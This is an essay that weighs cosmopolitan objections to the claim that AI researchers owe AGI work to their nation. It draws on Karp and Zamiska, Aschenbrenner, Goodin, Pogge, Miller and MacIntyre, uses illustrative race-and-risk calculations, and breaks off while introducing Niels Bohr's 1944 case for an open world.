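# Cosmopolitan Objections to Treating AGI Development as National Service

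## The claim that AI researchers owe their work to their country

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. A handful of companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and some technologists argue that the people building it owe that work to their country. The argument began with weapons and military software. Its general form, the service argument, holds that engineers owe their skills to the defence of the democratic state that made their success possible. Cosmopolitans object that nobody can owe one nation a technology whose dangers and benefits fall on everyone alive.

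Suppose a researcher at one of these companies in California works on training methods, has never had anything to do with the armed forces, and could move next month to a start-up that designs drugs. A senior colleague tells her that the United States is in a contest with China to reach AGI first, that very few people can do what she does, and that staying to help her country win is a civic duty, like jury service. The colleague may be right, but the claim needs a good deal of argument, and the people who made most of that argument were writing about drones and targeting software.

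### The service argument

The fullest statement of this claim comes from two executives of Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis and AI software for armed forces and intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska (2025) write that the technology sector has "an affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". By "affirmative" they mean a duty to do something, beyond keeping out of the way. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, on X, where it drew 32 million views within days, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Critics called the post evidence of "techno-fascism", according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). That label doesn't help much in judging the argument, parts of which many people who dislike Palantir would accept.

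Karp and Zamiska write as polemicists and never lay out their argument step by step. Their argument, as reconstructed from the book and the 22 points, needs four premises.

1. Debt: government money, military demand and the legal protection of individual rights made Silicon Valley possible, and people who prosper through such help owe help in return.
2. Shared good: defence protects everyone in the country, including those who contribute nothing to it, so an engineer who lives under that protection and declines to help leaves the cost to others.
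3. Authority: an elected government decides when the country uses force. Engineers may oppose the decision as citizens, but they should not deny soldiers good equipment because they dislike it.
4. Adversaries: rival states will build AI weapons whatever American engineers do, so a refusal only changes who has the better ones.

If all four hold, the people able to write the software on which defence now depends ought to help write it.

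Much of the historical evidence for the debt is solid. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made early personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The US Air Force supported the research behind J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, one of the founding documents of the field. But Karp and Zamiska combine this debt with another, for the protection of individual rights against the state, which they say took its modern form in "the West". That second debt is owed to a political tradition spread over many countries, and it is harder to see why it should be repaid to the US Department of Defense.

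The shared-good premise is a complaint that engineers are free riders who enjoy the American security umbrella but are, in the book's words, "responsible for none of its costs". The 22 points take this complaint to its conclusion by calling for universal national service, so that the country fights its next war only if everyone shares the risk.

The usual example for the authority premise is a rifle. If a Marine asks for a better one, the country should build it, and the same goes for software, while the debate about whether the Marine should be abroad continues separately. The argument depends on this premise more than it seems to. An engineer in a dictatorship may also owe the state her schooling and her first job, yet few people would conclude that she must build its weapons. If such a debt obliges anyone to build weapons, it does so only when the state has a decent claim to decide what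 they are for, and Karp and Zamiska assume that a democracy has one.

### From military software to AGI

Karp and Zamiska describe AGI as a computing intellect that could rival the human mind in abstract reasoning and problem solving, and they worry that the companies close to it will not let the military use their models. But they ask only for drone swarms, robots and a defence department that knows how to buy them. In *America's Discontent with Democracy*, a favourable review, the law professor Dessauer reads the book as a call for a new Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb) to give America and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced AI weapons. Unlike a targeting system, which is a product that a soldier uses, AGI would be a general capacity from which weapons, medicines and most other things could come, so each premise has to be extended to cover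 it.

In his long essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the United States would set up a national AGI project, meaning AGI development that one state leads, directs or closely controls for its own security. He expected a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, which Congress would help to fund and oversee. It would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than a military takeover of the laboratories. He predicted that by 2026, 2027 or 2028 the core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to quit.

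The authority premise is the one Aschenbrenner changes most. He argues that democratic governments control the military and that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will at first be the most powerful military weapon, so democratic governments must control it. In his view, leaving it with a chief executive would be like handing the nuclear arsenal to a private citizen. Karp and Zamiska use the premise to argue that engineers should not second-guess the customer, while Aschenbrenner uses it to argue that the company cannot keep sole command of what it has made.

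Defence also becomes a larger shared good. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that it will first be used to find countermeasures against superhuman hacking, stealthy drones that could destroy the nuclear deterrent, and new biological weapons. If he is right, AGI will make up most of defence rather than being one input to it. The adversary premise becomes more alarming too. Karp and Zamiska describe rivals who build their own weapons, while Aschenbrenner describes rivals who steal American ones by copying a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained system.

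The idea of a debt to the country has nearly disappeared from his argument. He says that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and that for those who get the call "it will be our duty to serve the free world—and all of humanity". This duty comes from being able to help, not from owing the state for the satellites and the grants, and it is meant to benefit humanity. Elsewhere in the essay he says that American laboratories must put the national interest first. Both can be true only if the national interest and humanity's interest coincide, and to support that he relies on the further claim that democracies have to win.

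Aschenbrenner says his main point is a forecast that the government project is coming, whether or not it is good, and that the open questions are when it starts and how competent it will be. So far the forecast has done badly. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked it on 21 May 2026 and found no voluntary merger of laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. The idea has persisted anyway. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined what such a project would need, including data-centre security, funding and a chain of command. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies of this kind are misdirecting AI policy.

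People can also want the state to take over AGI without believing in national service. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls on the American left to expropriate the AI companies because oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction, and he counts the industry's growing place inside the security state among the dangers. So believing that AGI belongs under public control does not by itself oblige a researcher to help build it.

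By the end of 2025, an AI company was using the language of national duty. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, Anthropic's head of national security said that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first" (Chhabra, 2025). He expected transformative "powerful AI" before the current administration leaves office, and he argued that the country leading in AI would shape the century's global order. He based the responsibility on the adversary and the shared good and, like Aschenbrenner, did not appeal to a debt. He described the contest as one between systems of government, "not peoples", and Chinese entrepreneurs cut off from the best AI as victims of their own government.

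### Taking part, not obstructing, withholding

"Help your country win" can mean at least three things, and both sides slide between them.

A duty to take part would require a researcher to stay in AI, or move into it, and put her skills at the state's disposal. Karp and Zamiska ask for this in their first point, as does Aschenbrenner when he imagines his friends reporting to a secure site in the desert.

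A duty not to obstruct is much lighter. The researcher may leave for the drug start-up, provided she does not stop others from doing the work. The test case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring machine learning into command-and-control systems, which Google gave up in 2018 after sustained protests by employees. By the reasoning of the rifle example, an employee does nothing wrong by signing a petition against the war, but she lets down the soldier who needed the software if she organises colleagues to end the contract.

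A duty to withhold is a duty to keep chips, models and trade secrets from rivals, which a pacifist could do without working on weapons. Most of Chhabra's testimony is about this duty. He asked for tighter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, and for limits on remote access to models. He also noted that Anthropic had already given up some sales by refusing service, since September 2025, to any company in the world with majority owners based in China or another restricted region.

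The premises do not support these duties equally. The duty to take part depends on the premise of a debt or a shared good, because only those explain why staying out would wrong anybody. The authority premise supports a duty not to obstruct but hardly anything more, since a government can be entitled to decide on a war without being entitled to any particular person's career. The adversary premise directly supports the duty to withhold, but it gives weaker support to the duty to take part, which would then depend on whether one more researcher makes a difference.

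Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot defend its secrets against the full force of Chinese espionage, and that only the intelligence agencies and government facilities could. If he is right, anyone who accepts the duty to withhold has to accept something like the national AGI project, with researchers working in it. If companies can protect their models well enough with ordinary help from the state, a person can favour strict export controls and still owe the project nothing.

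Even the duty not to obstruct depends on how well the government uses its authority. The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025), a review that welcomes the call to Silicon Valley, criticizes Karp and Zamiska for never reckoning with Iraq or Afghanistan and for treating distrust of the national security establishment as a kind of nihilism. Dessauer asks when refusing to cooperate with the government might be patriotic, and notes that the book leaves the question open. A defender could reasonably reply that elections, courts and Congress exist to catch the government's mistakes, and that engineers have no better record. That reply is fair for rifles, which the country can take back after ending a war, but weaker for a technology that, on Aschenbrenner's own account, could go wrong beyond anyone's control in a single year.

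### Whether the debt exists

The best-developed argument that people can owe something to a state because they benefit from it rests on the principle of fair play. According to this principle, when people keep up a joint enterprise by accepting its rules, those who benefit must accept them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces the objections. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and gave each adult a day to run it. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts from your window, but you never signed up. Nozick thought you obviously don't have to give your day, since otherwise anybody could put you in debt by doing you favours you did not request. A. John Simmons distinguished receiving a benefit from accepting it. Nobody can decline national defence, for example. Most people also see such benefits as things they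 have bought from the government with their taxes.

The researcher can make all of these arguments. She did not ask for the CIA's purchases of satellite equipment in Mountain View, which happened before she was born. The companies that sold the equipment were paid for it, and she pays tax on her salary.

George Klosko replies that Nozick chose a trivial good. He argues that merely receiving a good that is indispensable to a satisfactory life creates an obligation if the good is worth the recipients' effort, we can presume that everyone benefits from it, and the scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly. Defence is among the strongest candidates for such a good. The tax reply also seems weak when soldiers risk being killed to supply the same good.

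Leaving my own view aside, the debt premise survives Nozick's objection only for goods that pass Klosko's test, and AGI has trouble passing it.

Aschenbrenner himself warns of "very real safety risks", so nobody can simply presume that everyone in the country would benefit from the project. The burdens would also fall on a few hundred people living under surveillance, while lawyers and bankers who receive the same protection would carry on as before. If a defender replies that fair shares need not be identical and that rare skills bring heavier ones, then the duty rests mainly on what a researcher can do rather than on what she has received.

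Simmons makes a related charge against Klosko's theory, that its talk of fairness disguises a duty to help supply essential goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises the same suspicion. If the charge is right, the researcher's reason to help is that people need protection. The benefits she has received are then irrelevant, and a separate argument is needed to show why she should protect Americans in particular.

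These theories also aim to prove less than the service argument needs. The fair play argument, when it succeeds, gives citizens a duty to obey the law, but no American law requires AI researchers to work for the government. Karp and Zamiska speak of a moral debt, so they could appeal instead to gratitude, which requires more than obeying the law. But people who owe gratitude rarely owe their benefactor the specific thing the benefactor most wants.

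Alex Priou calls the spirit of Karp and Zamiska's book noble but argues that the American Constitution does not support the debt they claim. Its patent clause has Congress secure inventors' private rights in their inventions and puts inventors under no further obligation to collaborate with the state. On his reading, the partnership that Karp and Zamiska want to restore is a twentieth-century change to the republic's founding bargain. Priou largely answers this objection himself by noting that historical necessity drove the country towards the partnership and that the Constitution was flexible enough to allow it. Silicon Valley also grew up under the changed bargain. These points support the historical case for the partnership, but they do not quite show that researchers owe the country their work, because a government that wanted repayment in labour could have written it into the contracts.

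In *A Republic, If You Can Build It*, Pedersen accepts that Silicon Valley owes a debt, but his rewritten first point says it is owed to "the world that made its rise possible" and asks engineers to repair the country and the planet. Karp and Zamiska's own history gives him some support, since one of their heroes of American science, the physicist Hans Bethe, was born in Germany.

### Special duties, general duties and cosmopolitanism

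A special duty is a duty to particular people because of a tie to them, such as a promise, a friendship or shared citizenship. If you have promised a friend that you will speak up if he reaches for a drink during Lent, you have to do so, but a stranger at the next table does not. A general duty is a duty to anyone at all. If you see somebody poison the drink of a woman you have never met, you must warn her, and so must anybody else who saw it. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, which calls general duties "natural duties".

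The debt premise tries to establish a special duty to one's country, like the duty one has to a friend. The appeal to rare skill only explains why a duty to help falls on a particular person, as sitting next to the poisoned glass does. It doesn't show which country's people she should help. So when the colleague tells the researcher that hardly anyone else can do her job, he gives her a reason to use her skill well, but not yet a reason to use it for the United States.

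Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person deserves equal moral concern, whatever their nationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cosmopolitanism distinguishes strict and moderate versions. A woman in Ohio might have fifty dollars to give after two floods, one in her own state and one in Bangladesh. Strict cosmopolitans say that her duty to help the Ohioans is no stronger, although some would let her give the money at home. Moderate cosmopolitans, including Samuel Scheffler, agree that she has duties to people everywhere but say that she also has special duties to her compatriots.

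A moderate cosmopolitan can therefore accept a fair amount of the service argument. She can agree that researchers owe their fellow citizens something extra, and even that this might take the form of defence work. But she denies that this extra duty cancels the general duty not to endanger other people without justification. Parents may help their own children with homework every evening and never help the neighbours' children, but they may not speed past the neighbours' school to get their own children home. Whether building AGI for one country is more like the homework or the driving depends on how much danger it puts other people in, which is where the argument from stakes for the whole species begins.

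## Why stakes for all of humanity might cancel the claim

People who want or expect a national AGI project mostly agree that AGI is dangerous, and Aschenbrenner warns of serious safety risks in the same essay that predicts the project. So cosmopolitans can take their main factual premise from their opponents. Their objection combines that premise with a claim about duties.

1. Every person counts equally as an object of moral concern, whatever their nationality.
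2. Building AGI exposes everyone alive to some risk of catastrophe, wherever the building happens.
3. A special duty to one group does not permit anybody to break a general duty to people outside it, such as the duty not to endanger them without justification.
4. A national AGI project endangers foreigners for the sake of one state's security, and that security does not justify the danger.
5. So researchers do not owe their country work on a national AGI project.

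If premises 3 and 4 are both true, they support a stronger conclusion, because the project would wrong foreigners and a researcher should not even volunteer for it. Most of the dispute is over premise 4, since a defender can accept the other premises and reply that the project makes foreigners safer too. But premise 3 also needs support, and the strength of the objection depends on what that support is.

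Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to the airport. When he gets into the car, you learn that he has just robbed a bank. The promise no longer binds you, and you owe him no apology for refusing. Now suppose he is innocent, but on the way to fetch him you find a badly injured cyclist. You take her to hospital because her need outweighs your promise, but the promise still counts for something, and you should probably pay for your friend's taxi. On an ordinary day you drive him there, but the promise doesn't allow you to run red lights, even if he is late.

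Cosmopolitans who say that nobody can owe AGI to a nation think the stakes cancel the duty, as in the bank robber's case. A milder cosmopolitan view treats the case like the cyclist's. The researcher in California did owe her country something, but the danger to everyone else outweighs it, and she should perhaps make it up by protecting hospitals from hackers. On the mildest view, as with the red lights, the national duty stands but there are limits on what she may do to fulfill it. She might then owe the project her work only if it kept the danger to outsiders below some level.

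### Goodin's lifeguard

The best argument for cancelling comes from the philosopher Robert Goodin. *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin 1988) points out that the special tie between compatriots can mean worse treatment as well as the better treatment most people assume. Goodin uses established law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, and the law often requires more care towards foreigners. A government may conscript its own citizens, even those living abroad, but international law has long exempted foreigners from its army, even those living on its territory. It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its borders, harming its own people downstream, but not one that flows into another country. It may let a factory's fumes harm its own citizens but not people across the border.

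Nuclear power is the case on his list closest to AGI. When he wrote, the American Price-Anderson Act capped the liability of civilian reactor operators at $560 million per accident. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had suffered an accident like Chernobyl's and polluted Canada, international law would not have let the cap limit what Canadians could recover. By the same logic, a government could ask its own citizens to bear some of the risk of an AGI project, as it asks them to accept conscription, but it would have no such claim on Canadians.

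If a special tie strengthened every duty, the duty not to harm compatriots should be stronger too, but in law it is weaker. One possible explanation is that a country works like a mutual-benefit society, whose members may impose burdens on one another because they share the benefits, while outsiders get neither. This resembles the idea of a debt in the service argument. Goodin rejects this explanation because it gives the wrong answer about who belongs. Guest workers may contribute for decades without becoming citizens, while someone severely disabled from birth may never contribute more than they receive and is still a full citizen, which most people think is right.

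Goodin's own explanation uses the example of hundreds of people on a beach watching someone drown. If they all dive in, they will get in one another's way and more people may drown, so it makes sense to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to do what was originally everyone's duty. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for similar reasons. Goodin thinks states work the same way. Everyone has general duties to everyone else, and making each state responsible for particular people is an efficient way to fulfil them. Duties to compatriots are therefore only "distributed general duties". All their moral force comes from the general duties behind them, so they cannot override those duties when this division of responsibility fails.

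Goodin describes some ways that dividing responsibility for people among states can fail. Refugees have no state to protect them, so they become the "residual responsibility" of all states together. Some states have too few resources for the people in their care. In a footnote, he adds that lawyers may fight as hard as they can for their clients only if everybody has a lawyer. He concludes that in the present world system it is "often-perhaps ordinarily-wrong" to give compatriots priority.

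Dividing responsibility for protecting people among their governments seems to work badly for AGI. A farmer in Malawi has a government whose job is to protect her, but that government has no say over what an American company trains in a data centre in Virginia. If American officials and researchers protect only Americans, nobody with influence over the training represents her interests. On Goodin's account, the researcher's duty to put Americans first then loses its only justification.

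That would cancel the priority, but the researcher would still have a general duty to help protect Americans along with everyone else. The lifeguard example also poses a problem for cosmopolitans, because Goodin says that bystanders should let the appointed lifeguard carry out the rescue unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent. A defender of the service argument could say that the elected government is the lifeguard and that researchers should stay out of its way. At most, this would establish a duty not to obstruct the government, which falls short of a duty to take part. A lifeguard's appointment also doesn't permit her to endanger swimmers on the next beach.

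Goodin's explanation of special duties may not be right, either. He retells William Godwin's puzzle, in which your house is on fire and you can rescue either your mother or a great public benefactor. Godwin chose the benefactor, and hardly anybody agrees with him. But it would be strange to say that you should save your mother because the world had assigned her to you. Goodin replies that arguments from personal attachment apply strongly to personal links and only weakly, if at all, to nationality. That seems fair, since most Americans have never met one another. Still, anyone who thinks that fellow citizens matter to one another for some further reason, even a weak one, will conclude that the global stakes do not cancel the duty.

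### Not harming before helping

Premise 3 can also be defended without denying duties to compatriots. Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, argues that the priority people may give to their own state and compatriots has a limited scope. He starts from a ranking that most people already accept, with the duty not to harm anyone unduly at the top. Below it come duties to help, which are strongest towards close family and weakest towards unrelated foreigners. National ties affect the order of the duties to help but not the duty not to harm.

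Pogge's own use of the ranking is controversial. He argues that rich countries harm the global poor, rather than merely failing to help them, through the international economic rules they uphold. *Rigorist cosmopolitanism* (2013) accepts his starting point but denies that a duty not to harm can apply to global institutions, and argues instead that each society must stop harming specific other societies. The case against a national AGI project can avoid this dispute, because a state that runs a dangerous project endangers other societies through its own actions, much as it would by letting a factory's fumes drift over the border.

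In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that how far favouritism may go depends on what it involves. Parents may buy their own child an expensive present when the money would do more good for poorer children. They may save their own child from death instead of two strangers, if they can't save all three. But they may not kill an innocent child to get organs for their own two children, even when nothing else will save them. Favouritism justifies much less when it requires causing harm, and McMahan thinks the limit is probably even stricter for compatriots than for parents, because the tie between compatriots is weaker.

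An AGI project differs from the organ case because the parent needs the stranger's child to die, whereas the project needs nobody's death. A catastrophe would be a side effect that its builders were trying to avoid. People often impose small risks on strangers for their own convenience, as when airlines fly over the houses of people who will never buy a ticket. So ranking the duty not to harm first can't mean forbidding every project that carries some risk to foreigners, or it would forbid much of modern life. It does mean that the risk must be small or that the people who bear it must get something in return, and a benefit to the builders' own country is not enough by itself. These requirements support setting red lights for an AGI project.

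It is also not obvious how the restriction applies to an individual. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, argues that Pogge makes an unjustified leap from what states do to what their citizens are responsible for. An American taxpayer could use this defence, since her money makes no difference to whether the project goes ahead, but it is harder for the researcher to use. The colleague who wants her to stay told her that very few people can do her job, which is as much a reason to think her share of the danger matters as to think her help does.

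### When every nation looks after its own

Goodin and Pogge ask whether one nation may put itself first, while Derek Parfit asked what happens when everybody does. Parfit (1979), *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, starts from the fact that ordinary morality gives different people different aims. You should look after your children, and your neighbour should look after hers. In some situations, if you both do what this morality tells you, both sets of children end up worse off than if neither of you had. Parfit's later book *Reasons and Persons* calls such a theory "directly collectively self-defeating", in a definition that Adams (1989) quotes. The definition assumes that everyone follows the theory successfully, so nobody in these cases has been selfish, careless or mistaken.

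Suppose two nations of equal size can each race to build AGI or hold back. Racing adds 3 points to a nation's own security and takes 4 points from the other's. The points are invented and stand for whatever makes people safer.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B +3 |
| A races | A +3, B −4 | A −1, B −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −4 by holding back. Racing therefore leaves A 3 points better off whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −1 each, though each would get 0 if both held back.

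The result needs very little national favouritism. Compatriot weight is how many times as much a fellow citizen's interests count as a foreigner's in a given judgement. If A's leader uses a compatriot weight of *w*, she scores racing at 3*w* − 4, which is positive when *w* is greater than 4/3. So she will race if she counts three of her own citizens as worth even slightly more than four foreigners. If she counted everyone equally, the score would be −1 and she would hold back. Two impartial leaders would therefore reach 0 without negotiating, but two mildly patriotic ones would need a treaty to get there.

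This argument should worry even people who reject cosmopolitanism, because it doesn't ask them to care about foreigners. A's leader wanted her own people to be secure, and by that measure she has done worse. Parfit proposed that people who believe they have special duties to their own people revise that belief for such cases, so that ideally everyone would do what is better for all the people they are each responsible for. A nation that accepts this revision still has a duty to its citizens, but fulfills it by cooperating with its rival.

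But both nations have to hold back. If A does and B doesn't, A ends at −4, its worst result. Parfit's argument therefore gives the researcher a good reason to support an agreement with China, and a much weaker reason to quit while Chinese researchers carry on. An impartial observer would still want A to hold back, since the two nations lose a total of 1 point if only one races and 2 if both do. Compared with both racing, A's citizens would be 3 points worse off so that the world could be 1 point better off, which is a lot to ask of them.

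The argument also depends on the numbers being roughly right. If racing took only 2 points from the other side, both nations would end at +1, and looking after one's own would work perfectly well. Whether racing for AGI takes closer to 4 points or 2 from the other side is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle.

### What defenders of national ties can keep

The political philosopher David Miller argues that duties to compatriots are more than a convenient way to divide up responsibility for people. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) holds that members of a group have special duties to one another when the group is valuable in itself, does not rest on injustice, and depends on those duties to be the kind of group it is. Friendship meets these conditions, and Miller thinks nations do too, partly because a shared national identity makes democratic deliberation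 and social justice possible. If he is right, Goodin has misdescribed the tie between compatriots. Americans would still owe one another something even if the world could find a more efficient way to divide up that responsibility, and pointing to the farmer in Malawi would not remove that duty.

However, Miller gives cosmopolitans most of what they need on the question of danger. He lets compatriots count for more when a state decides whom to help, but he demands strict impartiality about harm, so a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure large benefits for its own people. He thinks the duty to step in when other states have failed to protect their citizens is comparatively weak. In economic and environmental matters, where fairness to foreigners conflicts with justice at home, he sees dilemmas that no simple rule of priority can settle. Pogge, a cosmopolitan, moved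 some way towards Miller's position. In his reply to Miller, *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), he agreed that a strong cosmopolitanism cuts back duties between associates further than is plausible and that a weak one is not distinctive, and he defended views in between.

Samuel Scheffler, the moderate cosmopolitan discussed earlier, gives the defenders a way to resist even the rule about harm. In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) describes the ordinary view of "associative duties", the duties people in the same group or relationship owe each other. On this view, you should sacrifice more for your brother than for a stranger, and you should often help him first when both need you. Some people also think you may do things for your brother that would otherwise be wrong, such as damaging somebody's property to get him help he badly needs. If they are right, and if the same holds for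 compatriots, a state could expose foreigners to a little more danger to save its own citizens than it could to save other foreigners.

Both conditions are doubtful. Scheffler calls the belief controversial and reports it without endorsing it. He also notes that ordinary morality can make it harder to justify harming your brother than harming a stranger. This is hard to reconcile with Goodin's evidence that governments may impose burdens on citizens that they may not impose on foreigners, so compatriots are probably not much like brothers.

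The same lecture contains a good argument against national favouritism, which Scheffler calls the distributive objection. Imagine three people, A, B and C, with no ties among them and equal duties to one another. Then A and B join a group whose members must put each other first. C now has a weaker claim on A and B, but their claim on C is unchanged. If A and B also enjoy their membership, or are richer than C, the new duties add to an advantage they already have. A and B may have joined voluntarily, but C did not agree to anything.

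In the case of AI, A and B are the citizens of countries with advanced AI companies, and C is most of the rest of the world. C already lacks the technology, and it loses again if A and B must put each other first in every decision about how to build it and how much risk to run. A contract that binds the researcher to the project doesn't answer this objection. Yet Scheffler doesn't claim that the objection defeats associative duties. He thinks that modern people believe both in those duties and in the equality that the objection rests on, and that the two beliefs really conflict. Anyone who says that the stakes outweigh the national duty is therefore relying on a way of weighing them that people have not agreed on.

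Alasdair MacIntyre's case for patriotism goes deeper than Miller's because it challenges premise 1. *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (MacIntyre, 1984) sets out a view on which people learn morality from a particular community, justify its rules by the goods of that community's life, and rely on their neighbours to hold them to it. On this view, a person who cuts herself off from her community is likely to lose her grip on moral standards altogether, rather than reach a neutral standpoint from which everyone counts equally. MacIntyre aimed to state the view as strongly as he could, not to recommend it over its liberal rival, and he concluded that each side was right about the danger of the other.

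MacIntyre says a patriot may never question the nation itself, which he describes as a project that links a shared past to a shared future. But her loyalty to any particular government depends on whether it serves that project. One of his examples is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed attempt to kill Hitler in 1944. So a researcher could be a patriot in MacIntyre's full sense and still refuse to help the government build AGI if she thought the effort was reckless. She would also have a patriotic reason to refuse, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would end the nation too.

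The patriot faces a problem when the danger is moderate and the nation has a good chance of winning. MacIntyre concedes that patriotism may require people to work on an enterprise that helps their nation but is bad for mankind. Trott chose to work inside Germany to save the country that had existed since 1871, which unavoidably strengthened the Nazis for a time. MacIntyre therefore accepts that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger".

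He counters that a state full of impartial citizens could not defend itself. Soldiers have to be willing to die without first deciding for themselves whether each war is right from everybody's point of view, so a country of cosmopolitans would depend on a minority who were not. This is a serious point about armies, where thousands of people must act together under fire, but it applies much less well to a few hundred researchers. Among other things, an AGI project needs their independent opinion on whether the system is safe, and a researcher who has agreed to stop asking that question is not much use as a safeguard.

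The claim that global stakes cancel the national duty now looks the weakest of the three. It depends on Goodin's theory that duties to compatriots have no force of their own, which Miller, MacIntyre and, more moderately, Pogge all give reasons to doubt. The claim that the stakes limit the duty is much stronger, since Miller accepts the main restriction and even MacIntyre admits the danger it guards against. Whether the stakes outweigh the duty depends on how large they are and how much more a compatriot counts than a foreigner.

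### How much more a compatriot would have to count

Suppose a nation of 340 million people, in a world of 8.2 billion, is deciding whether to race for AGI. Racing would add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. It would also cut the risk of foreign domination by 10 percentage points, and domination would harm each victim half as much as death would. The population figures are roughly real, but the estimates of risk and harm are illustrative.

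The expected loss from racing is 1 per cent of 8.2 billion lives, or 82 million, of which 3.4 million are compatriots and 78.6 million are foreigners. If racing spares only compatriots from domination, the expected gain is 10 per cent of 340 million people times half a life, or 17 million lives. Racing is then clearly worthwhile if only compatriots count, since it gains 17 million lives and loses 3.4 million, but clearly not if everyone counts equally, since the total loss of 82 million is nearly five times the gain.

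Racing breaks even when the nation's net gain of 13.6 million, multiplied by the compatriot weight *w*, equals the foreigners' loss of 78.6 million. That gives a *w* of about 5.8, so a fellow citizen would have to count almost six times as much as a foreigner for the race to be worth running.

| Whom racing spares from domination | Expected gain | Expected loss | Compatriot weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
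| Compatriots only | 17 million lives | 82 million lives | about 5.8 |
| Everyone | 410 million lives | 82 million lives | none |

Whether a weight of 5.8 is too much depends on what the weight is for. Few people object when rich governments spend far more than six times as much on a citizen's schooling as on a foreign child's, but schooling is a form of help. The 78.6 million is an expected loss that the project would impose on people who gain nothing from it. Miller, whose sympathies lie with compatriots, gives them no extra weight when a state violates foreigners' basic rights for its own people's benefit. A defender could answer that imposing a 1 per cent risk is less bad than inflicting a certain harm, and that Miller's rule doesn't straightforwardly cover risks. That may be right, but it seems unlikely to justify raising the weight from 1 to 5.8.

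In the second row, the rival's victory would mean domination for everyone on Earth. The gain from racing is then 10 per cent of 8.2 billion people times half a life, or 410 million lives, against the same loss of 82 million. The gain is five times the loss, so racing passes without any favouritism. A foreigner who cared only about herself would want the nation to race, since her expected loss is 1 per cent of a life and her expected gain is 5 per cent, though she might still object that nobody had consulted her.

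With equal weights, racing breaks even if it saves about 1.64 billion people from domination, a threshold that falls between the two rows. That is a fifth of humanity, made up of every compatriot and some 1.3 billion foreigners. The result also depends on the risk of catastrophe. If racing added more than 5 percentage points to that risk, the second row would fail too. The sums count only people alive today, so anyone who cares about future generations should count human extinction as a much greater loss.

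The strongest reply to the cosmopolitan objection uses cosmopolitan premises. A defender who relies on the first row has to explain why one American should count as much as six Kenyans. A defender who relies on the second row can accept that everyone counts equally and attack premise 4 by arguing that the project is good for Kenyans. Aschenbrenner leans towards this second argument when he speaks of serving "all of humanity", as does Chhabra when he says that the contest is not between peoples.

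By MacIntyre's definition, supporting your country because its victory would be best for humanity isn't patriotism. He recalls that during the First World War, Max Weber supported Germany because it stood for *Kultur*, and Émile Durkheim supported France because it stood for civilisation. Both were loyal to an ideal, and an ideal gives people of every nationality the same reason to act. If an American victory in the race for AGI really would be best for everyone, a Kenyan engineer has as much reason as a Californian to help bring it about, and the Californian's debt to the country that paid for her schooling is irrelevant. Her duty would also end if an American lead stopped being best for everyone, or if she found a better way to protect people, such as working on methods for checking that both sides were keeping an agreement.

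The second row holds only if a democracy with the power to dominate the world would treat foreigners far better than its rivals would. Racing lowers the risk that a rival will dominate the world, but it also raises the chance that the racer will. If American domination would be as bad for Kenyans as Chinese domination, an American victory spares Kenyans nothing, the gain shrinks back towards 17 million lives, and the defender again needs her compatriot weight of 5.8.

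## Niels Bohr's case for an open world

The calculations in the last section assumed a race in which each nation decided whether to run without seeing what the other was doing. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the atom, told the American and British governments that they could change this. He wanted an open world, in which all nations have free access to information about each other's technical and military efforts. Cosmopolitans have good reason to count him as one of their own, since Bohr (1950) wrote in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* that people needed to appreciate the duties of "world citizenship" more than ever. But he had also spent a year and a half helping the Allies build the atomic bomb.

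### From Copenhagen to Hyde Park

Early in 1943 the British secretly invited Bohr to leave occupied Denmark and join their scientific work. The archivist Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, explains that Bohr declined because he did not think anyone could build a bomb before the war ended. That September, in danger of arrest, he escaped by boat to Sweden, as did thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent. The British flew him to England, and once he heard how far the project had got, he agreed to join the British team going to Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory in New Mexico.

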